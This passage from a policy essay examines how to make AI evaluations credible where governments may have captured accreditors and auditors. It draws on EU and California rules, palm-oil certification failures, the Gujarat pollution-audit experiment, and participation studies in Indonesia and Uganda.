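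Accreditation from abroad is the quickest option, because the foreign accreditor already exists. Its assessors can apply the same standards, and other members of the global agreement will recognise the result. But international guidance has encouraged accreditors who work across borders to consult the local accreditor and involve its staff, which could give the ministry's appointees a role again. The investigator should ask who will carry out the assessment, as she would with a foreign audit firm.

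A 2008 European Union regulation requires evaluators to apply to the single national accreditor of the member state where they are established. They may go elsewhere only if that state has no national accreditor, or if its accreditor doesn't cover their kind of work or hasn't passed peer evaluation for it. An honest laboratory in a member state with a captured accreditor therefore can't leave until the accreditor's peers act against it. The rule prevents evaluators from shopping for the most lenient accreditor, but it also makes delays in peer evaluation more harmful.

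The Southern African Development Community Accreditation Service (SADCAS), based in Botswana, is the main example of an accreditor shared by several states. It serves more than a dozen countries that have no national accreditor. South Africa's accreditor helped it develop, and Norway provided early funding. Each government names a national contact point, which helps local applicants but doesn't decide who gets accreditation. SADCAS has since joined the mutual recognition system, so a small country can have internationally recognised laboratories without paying for its own accreditor.

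Its founders set it up to address a shortage of money and assessors, so its success doesn't show that a regional body can resist capture. The structure should help, because no single country's minister can dismiss its head. But several governments could still agree to leave one another's systems alone, and the host country has more influence than the others. A government that already controls a national accreditor also has little reason to give up that control. It may be easier to give a regional body responsibility for AI from the start, before national accreditors have staff and income that depend on it. An international AI oversight body answerable to several governments would face similar problems on a larger scale ("Testing the current plans for international AI evaluation").

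Assurance Services International (ASI), a German company, does not depend on governments' consent in this way. The Forest Stewardship Council set it up in 2006 to accredit the certifiers who apply its forestry standard, and ASI now also works for other scheme owners, including the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO). It checks certifiers by visiting their offices and watching their audits, and it can suspend certifiers. Certifiers need ASI's approval to issue certificates under these schemes, and no minister can grant it instead. But scheme owners and certifiers both earn more when more companies join, so they have a financial reason to tolerate weak audits.

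### The palm-oil auditors

The RSPO's members include growers, food manufacturers, banks and environmental groups. Growers choose and pay private certifiers to check their plantations against the RSPO's standard. In November 2015 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, and the Malaysian organisation Grassroots published *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a report on how well the certifiers did this in Malaysia and Indonesia.

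It described auditors who missed indigenous people's land claims, the clearing of valuable forest and the abuse of migrant workers. Some assessments were so poor that plantation companies could use them to justify clearing land they should have protected. The report also accused some auditors of colluding with companies to hide violations, and blamed the RSPO and its monitoring of auditors for letting this continue.

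The RSPO's members responded that month with a resolution to improve the quality and oversight of assessments, and the RSPO set up a task force to carry it out. In 2019, EIA's *Who Watches the Watchmen? 2* concluded that the task force had missed its deadlines and that the same kinds of failure continued. The RSPO pointed to reforms already under way and gave the work to a permanent committee on assurance.

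EIA chose its cases because they had gone wrong, so the cases can't show what share of audits were bad. In a 2018 study of Indonesian plantations, Kimberly Carlson and colleagues estimated that certification reduced deforestation by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.6% a year, although certified plantations had little forest left to lose. They found no clear effect on fires. The scheme could have reduced deforestation and still missed many of the abuses that EIA described. Satellites can detect lost forest, but an auditor has to talk to villagers and workers to find a disputed land claim or a confiscated passport.

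ASI's independence from the Indonesian and Malaysian governments did not protect the audits from the influence of the companies that paid for them. An AI scheme owner that hired a similar accreditor would still have to change who chooses and pays the evaluators.

### European rules for evaluators of general-purpose models

AI regulators have begun to write their own rules on who may evaluate models. The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", and the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains how developers can meet them. Signatories promise to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they fail to find suitable evaluators.

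The code gives examples of suitable qualifications: a relevant doctorate, publications or equivalent experience; having designed an evaluation method that others have reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in the field. Someone from a poor country could have one of these qualifications without a famous employer, though published research and experience with advanced models are easier to get in rich countries.

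The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these developers, is working on a system for scoring evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, the office discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July. Evaluators would earn scores for qualifications and independence, and should be free from the model provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally welcomed the proposal but asked for clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office may still change its views.

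The AI Office's role does not yet amount to accreditation, because nothing published so far has it watching evaluators at work or suspending them. The European think tank interface had earlier called for the AI Office to run a clear accreditation scheme, which would give evaluators in a captured member state an accreditor outside their government's control.

The European Commission has separate rules for experts it appoints to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It also considers any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission can dismiss one whose independence comes into serious doubt. The provider can object to an expert, but members of the public have no right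 to do so.

All these tests concern ties to AI providers. A laboratory whose licence depends on a ministry that buys AI could pass them, because the ministry is a customer rather than a provider. The declaration of interests might reveal the connection, but only if the laboratory counted its own government as an interest.

### Notified bodies

For some AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, the AI Act requires approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before they go on sale. The state examines the applicant, often with the help of the national accreditor, and notifies the Commission and the other member states, who can object. The Commission can also investigate later doubts about a notified body's competence. A notified body's certificates are valid throughout the EU, so any lenient approvals in a captured member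 state would also apply in the other 26.

Few of these arrangements are ready. The European Commission cited delays in designating assessment bodies and a lack of agreed standards when it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), Parliament and Council adopted the change in June 2026. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

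Even the new dates may leave too little time. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects that designation might not begin until early 2027, because the Union and its member states must first adopt further legislation. That would leave about 18 months to designate the bodies and assess the products. A state in a hurry could be tempted to approve a weak applicant, and other states that need the same notified bodies would have less reason to object.

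None of this would help a benefits claimant much. The AI Act treats systems that decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but it lets providers do the conformity assessment themselves. If the imagined country joined the EU, its welfare AI system could go on the market without being assessed by a notified body.

### California's two laws

California passed two laws in September 2026 that separate official recognition from permission to work. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

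The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its requirements for designation. Under the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it must consider applicants' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the party they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations, for reasons including false statements, poor records and conduct that casts doubt on their integrity. Designated organisations will report every year on their methods and on funding changes that affect their independence.

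The bill doesn't require developers to hire an evaluator. An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but it doesn't settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier versions went further. The Attorney General would have designated evaluators for three years at a time, and courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped both provisions. A captured evaluator can therefore do less damage, because passing its audit can't shift the burden of proof to the injured person. But developers also have less reason to seek an evaluation.

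California's AB 1405 comes close to a register of auditors in which no authority decides who may join. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists what they must supply, including their accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and their standard operating procedure, from which they may remove trade secrets. The agency publishes this information with a statement that registration isn't an endorsement. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond.

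The register will show an auditor's methods and credentials, but the law doesn't require the agency to publish audit results or misconduct reports, so readers won't learn whether an auditor has ever failed a system. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, up to five times what India first set aside for AI trust and safety.

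The law treats licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules as meeting its standards for independence and reporting, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This spares accountants duplicate rules and relies on a board with experience disciplining them. It also gives established audit firms an easier path than newcomers, an advantage Stigler would have expected them to seek. Rules about evaluators' own finances raise further problems, including the loopholes that *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds in the industry standard AEF-1 ("Appointing, paying and re-checking evaluators").

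### An applicant from a captured country

Suppose the laboratory from the imagined country applies under each set of rules. It has good engineers and no ties to any developer, but the ministry can revoke its licence.

| Rules | What the laboratory has to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| EU scoring of external evaluators | Qualifications and independence from the model's provider | Could score well |
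| Experts appointed by the European Commission | Independence from AI providers, declaration of interests | Could qualify, though the Commission may choose others |
| EU notified bodies | Establishment in a member state, or an agreement between its country and the Union | Excluded without such an agreement |
| California's SB 813 | Expertise and independence from the party it assesses | Could qualify to assess developers, less easily to assess the ministry |
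| California's AB 1405 | Registration details, and no relationship likely to impair its independence from the organisation it audits | Could register and list its national accreditation as a credential |

These results are predictions, since three of the five schemes are unfinished. The two Californian laws come closest to addressing the problem, because they cover control by the organisation under assessment, which could be a ministry. If the organisation under assessment is the developer, the ministry's power over the laboratory may go unexamined. The laboratory could also advertise its Californian registration number at home, where few people would know that registration is not an endorsement.

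The same openness would help an honest laboratory that had lost its accreditation for failing a system the ministry had bought. Neither the two Californian laws nor the European code requires accreditation from the applicant's own country. The laboratory could gain recognition abroad and show it to a lender, though a local court might still insist on accreditation from the national body.

Regulators could better distinguish these two laboratories by asking every applicant which public bodies can close it, cut its funding or prosecute its staff, and whether it evaluates systems those bodies use. They needn't reject every applicant that answers yes, because that would exclude almost every evaluator in some countries. They could accredit the laboratory to evaluate other systems but not the ministry's.

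For the welfare system, the investigator could ask the foreign institute to seek accreditation in its own country for the tests it runs. The legal-aid group is unlikely to be able to afford accreditation. It could instead publish its sampling method, funding, reviewers' qualifications and anonymised examples of its decisions, and invite a foreign university to repeat some of those decisions. A judge could then examine the group's work even if the national accreditor refused to recognise the group.

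## Appointing, paying and re-checking evaluators

Accreditation can show that a laboratory is able to do honest work, but the laboratory still has to win its next contract. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, a reputation for leniency brings in business. A developer can avoid the laboratory that failed its last system, and other laboratories will notice that failing a system can lose them work.

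*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a second pressure. A client who only wants a favourable report will buy the cheapest one, and an auditor can charge less by skipping the measurements.

Letting clients choose their evaluators can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose, as before, that an honest evaluator misses 10% of faults. A developer with a faulty system hires up to five evaluators in turn, hides any fails and publishes the first pass. If the evaluators' misses are independent, the developer has a 41% chance of getting a pass. If 60% of systems are sound, a system with a published pass would then have a 79% chance of being sound, instead of 94%.

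### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a private auditor, who had to measure its air and water pollution in three seasons and report to the plant and the state's pollution board. Under the court's safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. Yet plants, auditors and the board all told researchers that the reports were unreliable.

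Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test a different arrangement. In two regions, 473 plants appeared to need these audits, and the researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
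3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats were the back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of these plants, so the researchers could measure how much auditors lied under the old rules.

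Low audit prices were one sign of false reporting. Plants under the old rules said they paid about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The readings were also suspicious. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and only 7% exceeded it. The back-checks put 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If the auditors' readings had bunched below the limit because plants cleaned up just enough to comply, or because a captured regulator set the limit just above what plants already emitted, the back-checks would have bunched there too. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found, perhaps because writing down a number just under the limit cost less than measuring.

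Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and these firms reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still put 39% of smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

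About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

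The board's penalties help to explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest audit. A captured regulator might have refused to allow the experiment, or might have accepted accurate reports and ignored them, in which case better incentives for auditors would have improved the information without reducing pollution.

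The researchers tested the four measures as one package because the sample was too small to test each separately. They have weaker evidence about two of the measures. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, and auditors who had recently experienced a back-check became more accurate at plants under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. Auditors could keep the higher fee and still file false reports if nobody checked their work, and a lenient auditor could still expect clients to rehire it if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

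They tentatively estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300 through lower pollution. But the experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Who pays, and who visits

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) is one of the few other studies to measure how payment affects auditors. It analysed 16,795 audits that one company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Most of the audits were for brands checking whether suppliers followed the brands' rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and safety. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The study compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories did not distort the results.

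| Difference between audits | Change in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| Factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| Best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
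| Visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, but possibly due to chance |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each extra year of experience added fewer. The auditing company mostly assigned auditors according to language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending particular kinds to the worst factories. But nobody back-checked these audits, and a longer list of violations could include more mistakes. The count also leaves out violations of workers' right to organise, because auditors interpreted that rule differently in different countries. As Bartley found in China, it is one of the rules auditors are most likely to bend to suit the state.

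When the factory or its agent paid, auditors recorded about 8% fewer violations, a small effect compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. This is possibly because the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually couldn't choose a lenient auditor. The studies differ too much to settle this, but they suggest that letting the audited party choose the auditor does more harm than letting it pay.

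The findings also support rotating individual evaluators, even if the laboratory keeps the contract. They give less support to treating degrees as a sign of quality, although a doctorate may matter more for testing AI models than for inspecting fire exits.

### How large the penalty has to be

A back-check deters lying only if the evaluator has enough to lose. Let $g$ be what the evaluator gains from a lie, such as a future contract. Let $p$ be the chance of a back-check, $d$ the chance that it detects the lie, and $F$ the penalty. The expected penalty is $pdF$, so lying doesn't pay if

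$$F > \frac{g}{pd}$$

With $p = 0.2$, as in Gujarat, and $d = 0.8$, the penalty must exceed $6.25g$. A laboratory that would gain $40,000 in new work by lying must stand to lose more than $250,000 if caught.

Capture makes deterrence harder in several ways. Captured back-checkers overlook lies, which lowers $d$. The authority may decline to punish a lie that it likes, so let $e$ be the chance that it imposes the penalty. The ministry may also punish honesty, for instance by ending the laboratory's licence after a fail. If honesty costs the laboratory $h$, the condition becomes

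$$F > \frac{g+h}{pde}$$

| Situation | $p$ | $d$ | $e$ | $h$ | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest back-checkers, certain penalty | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | $6.25g$ |
| Half the back-checkers captured | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | $12.5g$ |
| Authority also punishes only half of detected lies | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | $25g$ |
| Ministry also punishes honesty | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | $2g$ | $75g$ |
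| Same, but with every report back-checked | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | $2g$ | $15g$ |
| Same, with only honest back-checkers | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $2g$ | $7.5g$ |

A laboratory can't lose more than it has. If its licence and assets are worth $500,000 and a lie earns $40,000, the largest possible penalty is $12.5g$, which is enough to deter lying in the first row of the table but slightly too little in the second. In the table's worst case, back-checking every report would not deter lying unless honest back-checkers replaced the captured ones. The formula assumes that evaluators care only about money. Many wouldn't lie for any sum, but a system shouldn't depend on finding those evaluators.

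Random checks suit routine work, where a laboratory that often lies will probably be caught eventually. A system that decides thousands of welfare claims may be evaluated only once, so if 20% of evaluations are back-checked at random, there is an 80% chance that nobody will re-check that one. It would make more sense to back-check every evaluation of such a system and use random selection for less important systems.

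### Who runs the pool, the draw and the checks

In Gujarat the researchers ran the draw and raised the money for the pool. The colleges that did the back-checks were certified to audit a different class of plants, so they didn't compete with the auditors for clients. But the experiment also relied on the pollution board to tell the plants about the new rules, and on a court that had already made the audits compulsory. A country with captured institutions needs substitutes for these bodies, and no single captor should be able to influence all of them.

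The draw is the easiest part to protect. If the organisers publish a numbered list of evaluators and announce how a future foreign lottery result will determine the winner, anybody can repeat the calculation.

The list is easier to corrupt than the draw. Suppose three of its ten evaluators are captured. A random draw then has a 30% chance of picking a captured one, and a system that passes has an 80% chance of being sound. If the ministry gets five more captured laboratories onto the list, the first figure rises to 53% and the second falls to 72%, even though the draw is still fair. Someone outside the ministry therefore has to decide who may join the list, which raises the problems of accreditation again.

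The pool needs an account that the captor can't freeze and a rule that the evaluator receives its fee whatever it finds. For the welfare system, a development bank could withhold part of its loan and pay the evaluator directly, or require the developer to pay a fixed share of the contract price into an account abroad. The loan agreement would make the evaluation compulsory without a new national law. Because the bank might want the project to look successful, it should commit the money before the evaluation begins, so that it can't cut the fee after a bad result.

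The back-checkers need to be independent of the evaluators, the ministry and whoever controls the list, especially when evaluators are paid for accuracy. If captured back-checkers report that a faulty system works, an honest laboratory that failed it will appear inaccurate and lose money. In Gujarat the worst-rated auditors earned a third less than the best-rated. Planted faults are a safer basis for bonuses, because the person who planted them knows what the evaluator should find.

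A single foreign organisation could run the pool, the draw and the checks more cheaply than three could. But a developer or government would then have only one organisation to lobby or threaten, instead of three.

### Back-checking a system that changes

Pollution also varies from day to day, so the Gujarat back-checks couldn't repeat the auditors' measurements exactly. AI systems can be harder to re-check, because a developer can update a model the day after a test and the same model can answer the same question differently. But a developer can also keep an exact copy of the tested version for re-checking, which is impossible with a past day's emissions.

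The evaluator should therefore record a digital fingerprint of the tested files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The back-checker can confirm that the code still matches before repeating the test. If neither can see the files, they have to infer from the model's answers whether the model has changed. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that looks for such changes. Like Kalkar and colleagues, they would tie each result to the version tested, and a certificate would expire or be downgraded after a major change. But experts haven't agreed on how large a change should require a new evaluation.

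When answers vary, back-checkers should compare error rates instead of single answers. Suppose the laboratory tests 500 rejected claims and reports that the system wrongly rejected 5% of them. A back-checker draws another 500. Two honest samples would usually produce rates within 2.7 percentage points of each other, so the back-checker flags the report if the second rate is above 7.7%. If the laboratory made up the 5% and the true rate is 12%, the back-checker will almost certainly flag the report, but if the true rate is 7%, this will happen only about 27% of the time.

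The back-checker could detect smaller lies by running the laboratory's own 500 claims through the same version of the model several times each. This removes the differences between samples and leaves only the model's inconsistency. A laboratory that chose easy claims would still pass this test, so the back-checker should also draw some new ones.

False alarms raise the penalty needed to deter dishonesty. If a back-check wrongly accuses an honest evaluator with probability $f$, an honest evaluator expects to lose $pfF$, and the penalty $F$ must exceed $g/(p(d-f))$. With $p = 0.2$, $d = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$, that is $8.3g$. One in five honest evaluators who face a back-check would also receive the penalty, and good laboratories might refuse the work. A failed back-check should therefore lead to a closer examination before anyone imposes a penalty.

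Some of the warning signs from Gujarat have equivalents in AI. Investigators could look for fees too low to pay for the computing, many systems scoring just above the pass mark, and access records showing fewer questions than the evaluator claims to have asked. Developers usually hold the access records, so investigators can't rely on them if the developer and the evaluator are colluding.

### How the AI proposals choose and pay evaluators

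The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American companies signed in September 2026, lets each company hire its own auditor. Each company must also form an internal team by 31 December to monitor its models' safety. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the accord has no penalty for missing the deadline. Stan reports that the companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

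Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do these audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its safety controls, give it a narrow task and publish a favourable report. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do them. The objection is still good, because two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

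Brundage and colleagues propose tighter terms, under which the lead auditor would own no shares in the company and other team members would disclose any they hold. Audit firms would keep audits separate from consulting, and people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for favourable auditors. Several of those making these proposals work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they too have an interest in how the market develops.

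The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight British and American organisations founded in December 2025, has put some of these ideas into its first standard, AEF-1. Under AEF-1, payment can't depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Bak-Coleman has criticised the standard for its loopholes. Disclosure is also a weak protection, because an evaluator that admits to getting most of its income from one developer still has to worry about losing that income.

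Other professions limit the share of an auditor's annual fees that can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers. An evaluator paid equally by the six companies in the accord, and by no one else, would get 16.7% of its income from each and exceed both limits. It could meet them by taking on other kinds of clients. In a captured country, the whole government should count as one client. Otherwise, a laboratory that gets 8% of its income from each of ten ministries would meet a 10% limit while depending on the state for 80%.

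All these terms help, but Gujarat already had rotation, workload limits and the threat of losing certification, and its auditors still lied when plants hired them. Brundage and colleagues also think that making the fee independent of the result isn't enough, because an evaluator may expect a favourable report to bring more work. Even an unpaid evaluator may soften its findings to get access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues called for progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, but didn't recommend a particular one because there was so little evidence. They suggested that payment could come from insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry-wide levy.

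Two more recent proposals would change who chooses the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would oversee accredited auditors and assign them to audits, funded by fees from developers who opt in. This is closer to the Gujarat design than the other proposals are, but a developer that disliked neutral assignment could presumably stay out. The memo also warns that federal agencies are losing their independence and becoming more open to partisan influence. A government that captured the clearinghouse would control the list of auditors, the funding and the assignments.

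The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises plans in which developers select and pay licensed verifiers. These include the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, and a Connecticut pilot that may approve up to five verifiers. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, so it would want an accurate evaluation.

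Insurance works only for harm that somebody has to pay for. Suppose the welfare system wrongly denies 10,000 people $2,000 each, a total loss of $20 million. If captured courts give each claimant a 1% chance of compensation, the insurer can expect to pay $200,000. It would expect to lose money by spending $300,000 on an evaluation to prevent those claims. The law may also protect the ministry from lawsuits, or the government may promise to cover the developer's losses.

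| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness if the government is the captor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw by researchers | Central pool | Regulator can refuse to cooperate or ignore the reports |
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Government has little reason to object to a weak audit of a system it uses |
| AEF-1 | Left to the parties | Left to the parties, but not according to results | Disclosure doesn't stop pressure from a ministry |
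| Brundage and colleagues | Prefer limits on developers' choice | No single model recommended | Terms mainly cover ties to developers |
| Federation of American Scientists | Federal clearinghouse | Developers, through fees | One captured body controls the whole process |
| Institute for Law and AI | Insurer has the incentive to choose well | Developer, through premiums | Captured courts make harm cheap |

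### The case for letting companies choose

Developers have some good reasons to want a say in choosing their evaluators. Different tests require different skills, and an evaluator chosen at random could lack the right ones. Developers must also trust evaluators with trade secrets and dangerous information. Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims and add expertise. That wording leaves much of the decision to the companies. Supporters of private verifiers argue that competition keeps technical standards up to date, and that legislators may understand the technology too poorly to write good rules.

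Duflo and colleagues also suggest that auditors in complex fields might serve for longer than one year, because it takes time to learn how a complicated company works. They add that where there are only a few auditors, each has a more valuable reputation to protect, which could encourage honesty even when clients choose their auditors. But they don't think reputation is enough without supervision, given the recent failures of large American audit and credit-rating firms.

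The organisers can address most of these concerns without giving the developer a free choice. They can limit the draw to evaluators with the right skills and security arrangements, and appoint whoever is drawn for a non-renewable three-year term. The evaluator would have time to learn, and couldn't earn another term by writing a lenient report.

The argument for letting the developer choose the evaluator is stronger when the government has captured the local institutions. A developer that hopes to sell the welfare system abroad may want an evaluator that foreign buyers respect, whereas the ministry would prefer one it controls. If these are the only options, the investigator should probably let the developer choose. It might be better to let each side reject one name before a random draw. Suppose two of the five evaluators on the list are captured. The developer rejects an honest one it considers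 too strict, and the claimants' lawyer rejects one of the captured ones. The chance of drawing a captured evaluator then falls from two in five to one in three. This is a small improvement, and it depends on the lawyer knowing which evaluators to distrust.

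## Giving local people a part in the evaluation

Besides rejecting a proposed evaluator, claimants can help decide what the evaluator tests, explain what a letter or a word means, gather evidence and vote on the findings. Someone who is good at one of these jobs may be useless at another, and a ministry can corrupt each in a different way, yet advocates of "participation" often recommend all of them at once.

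### Four roles

| Role | What it can add to credibility | What it can add to legitimacy | How a captor can misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Tests of harms that outsiders don't know about | Claimants recognise their own complaints in the tests | Friendly groups choose harmless topics |
| Supplying knowledge of language and context | Fewer misread files and answers | Little, since few people see this work | Interpreters soften what claimants say |
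| Collecting evidence | Cases from people and places outsiders cannot reach | People may trust a collector they know | Officials brief witnesses or threaten collectors |
| Sharing the power to decide | Little, except that a finding becomes harder to bury | Potentially the most, if people accept those who vote | Friendly groups outvote the rest |

Suppose the ministry texts claimants to ask for missing documents, often on a phone that several families share. Many claimants never see the request, and the system rejects their claims because they didn't answer. An engineer who compared the system's decisions with the files would find these rejections correct, but someone who knew about the shared phones would test whether the messages reached the claimants.

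Dias describes a method that Somos Civic Lab is developing in Latin America to let affected communities look for faults in AI systems. The group teaches policymakers and community members about AI, has them deliberate, and then invites developers and deployers to improve their systems. Participants can influence the choice of tests, but nobody has to accept their conclusions.

Giving local people a vote would make the process seem fairer to many people, but it wouldn't make the findings more accurate, because voting that a system is fair doesn't change how many valid claims it rejects.

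### Village roads in Indonesia

Participation might guard against capture because the people a bad project hurts have a reason to watch it, and there are too many of them to bribe. But each of them gains only a little from watching, and local leaders may decide who takes part.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared local participation with government audits in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to surface a road with money from a World Bank-financed national programme. Olken randomly chose some villages to be told in advance that the central government's audit agency would certainly audit them, rather than with the usual chance of about 4%. Separately, some villages received 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting where project officials accounted for the money. Others received the invitations with an anonymous comment form, and an outsider read a summary of the comments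 aloud at the meeting.

To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent, and found that about 24% of the money was missing on average.

| Treatment | Change in the share of money missing |
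|---|---|
| Certain government audit | About 8 percentage points lower |
| Invitations | 2 to 3 points lower, possibly due to chance |
| Invitations and comment forms | 1.5 to 3 points lower, possibly due to chance |
| Same, with forms distributed through schools | 5 to 9 points lower, though chance could explain some of the estimates |
| Same, with forms distributed by neighbourhood heads | 1 to 4 points higher, possibly due to chance |

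The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people, almost all of them ordinary villagers. They also reduced the share of wages that went missing by 14 to 22 percentage points, but had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the difference, because villagers seem to have known more about the stolen materials than about the stolen wages. A worker who exposed wage theft might recover her own pay, whereas exposing the theft of materials would get everyone a thicker layer of rock, so each villager could leave it to somebody else.

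Similarly, a woman whose claim the system rejected has good reason to check her own file, but little reason to spend weeks reading strangers' files. If the evaluation needs a random sample, someone will have to pay people to read the files.

Leaders can capture participation, as happened with the comment forms. When neighbourhood heads distributed the forms, the ratings returned were more favourable to the project (0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 when schools distributed them), even though more money was missing. The heads had apparently given the forms to people who would rate the project well.

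Olken concluded that audits from above can work even in a very corrupt country, but these audits also relied on villagers. Auditors read their findings at an open village meeting, and prosecutions were rare, so officials mostly had to fear their neighbours. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken's estimates suggest that audits reduced the missing share to about 6%. The audits also made relatives of the project's head 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, perhaps because auditors didn't check for favouritism in hiring.

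The audit agency in Olken's study belonged to a central government that had no obvious reason to protect a village head. In the imagined country, the ministry itself is under suspicion, so the result supports using an outside evaluator the ministry cannot control rather than trusting an audit by the ministry.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, re-analysed Olken's experiment and found that participation did substantially reduce missing money in villages that expected no audit. The effect disappeared where there was an audit, and they argue that people stop watching when a credible authority is already watching. If they are right, participation matters most where official oversight is absent or plainly captured. But their evidence comes from the same villages, so a new experiment would be a better test.

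### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

The strongest evidence for participation came from Uganda. In *Power to the People* (2009), Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson reported on a trial in 50 rural clinics. At half of them, facilitators gave villagers and staff a report card on their clinic, helped each group write a plan, and brought them together to agree on improvements. A year later, these clinics were treating 20% more outpatients, and fewer children under five were dying nearby, a fall of 33% according to the original article.

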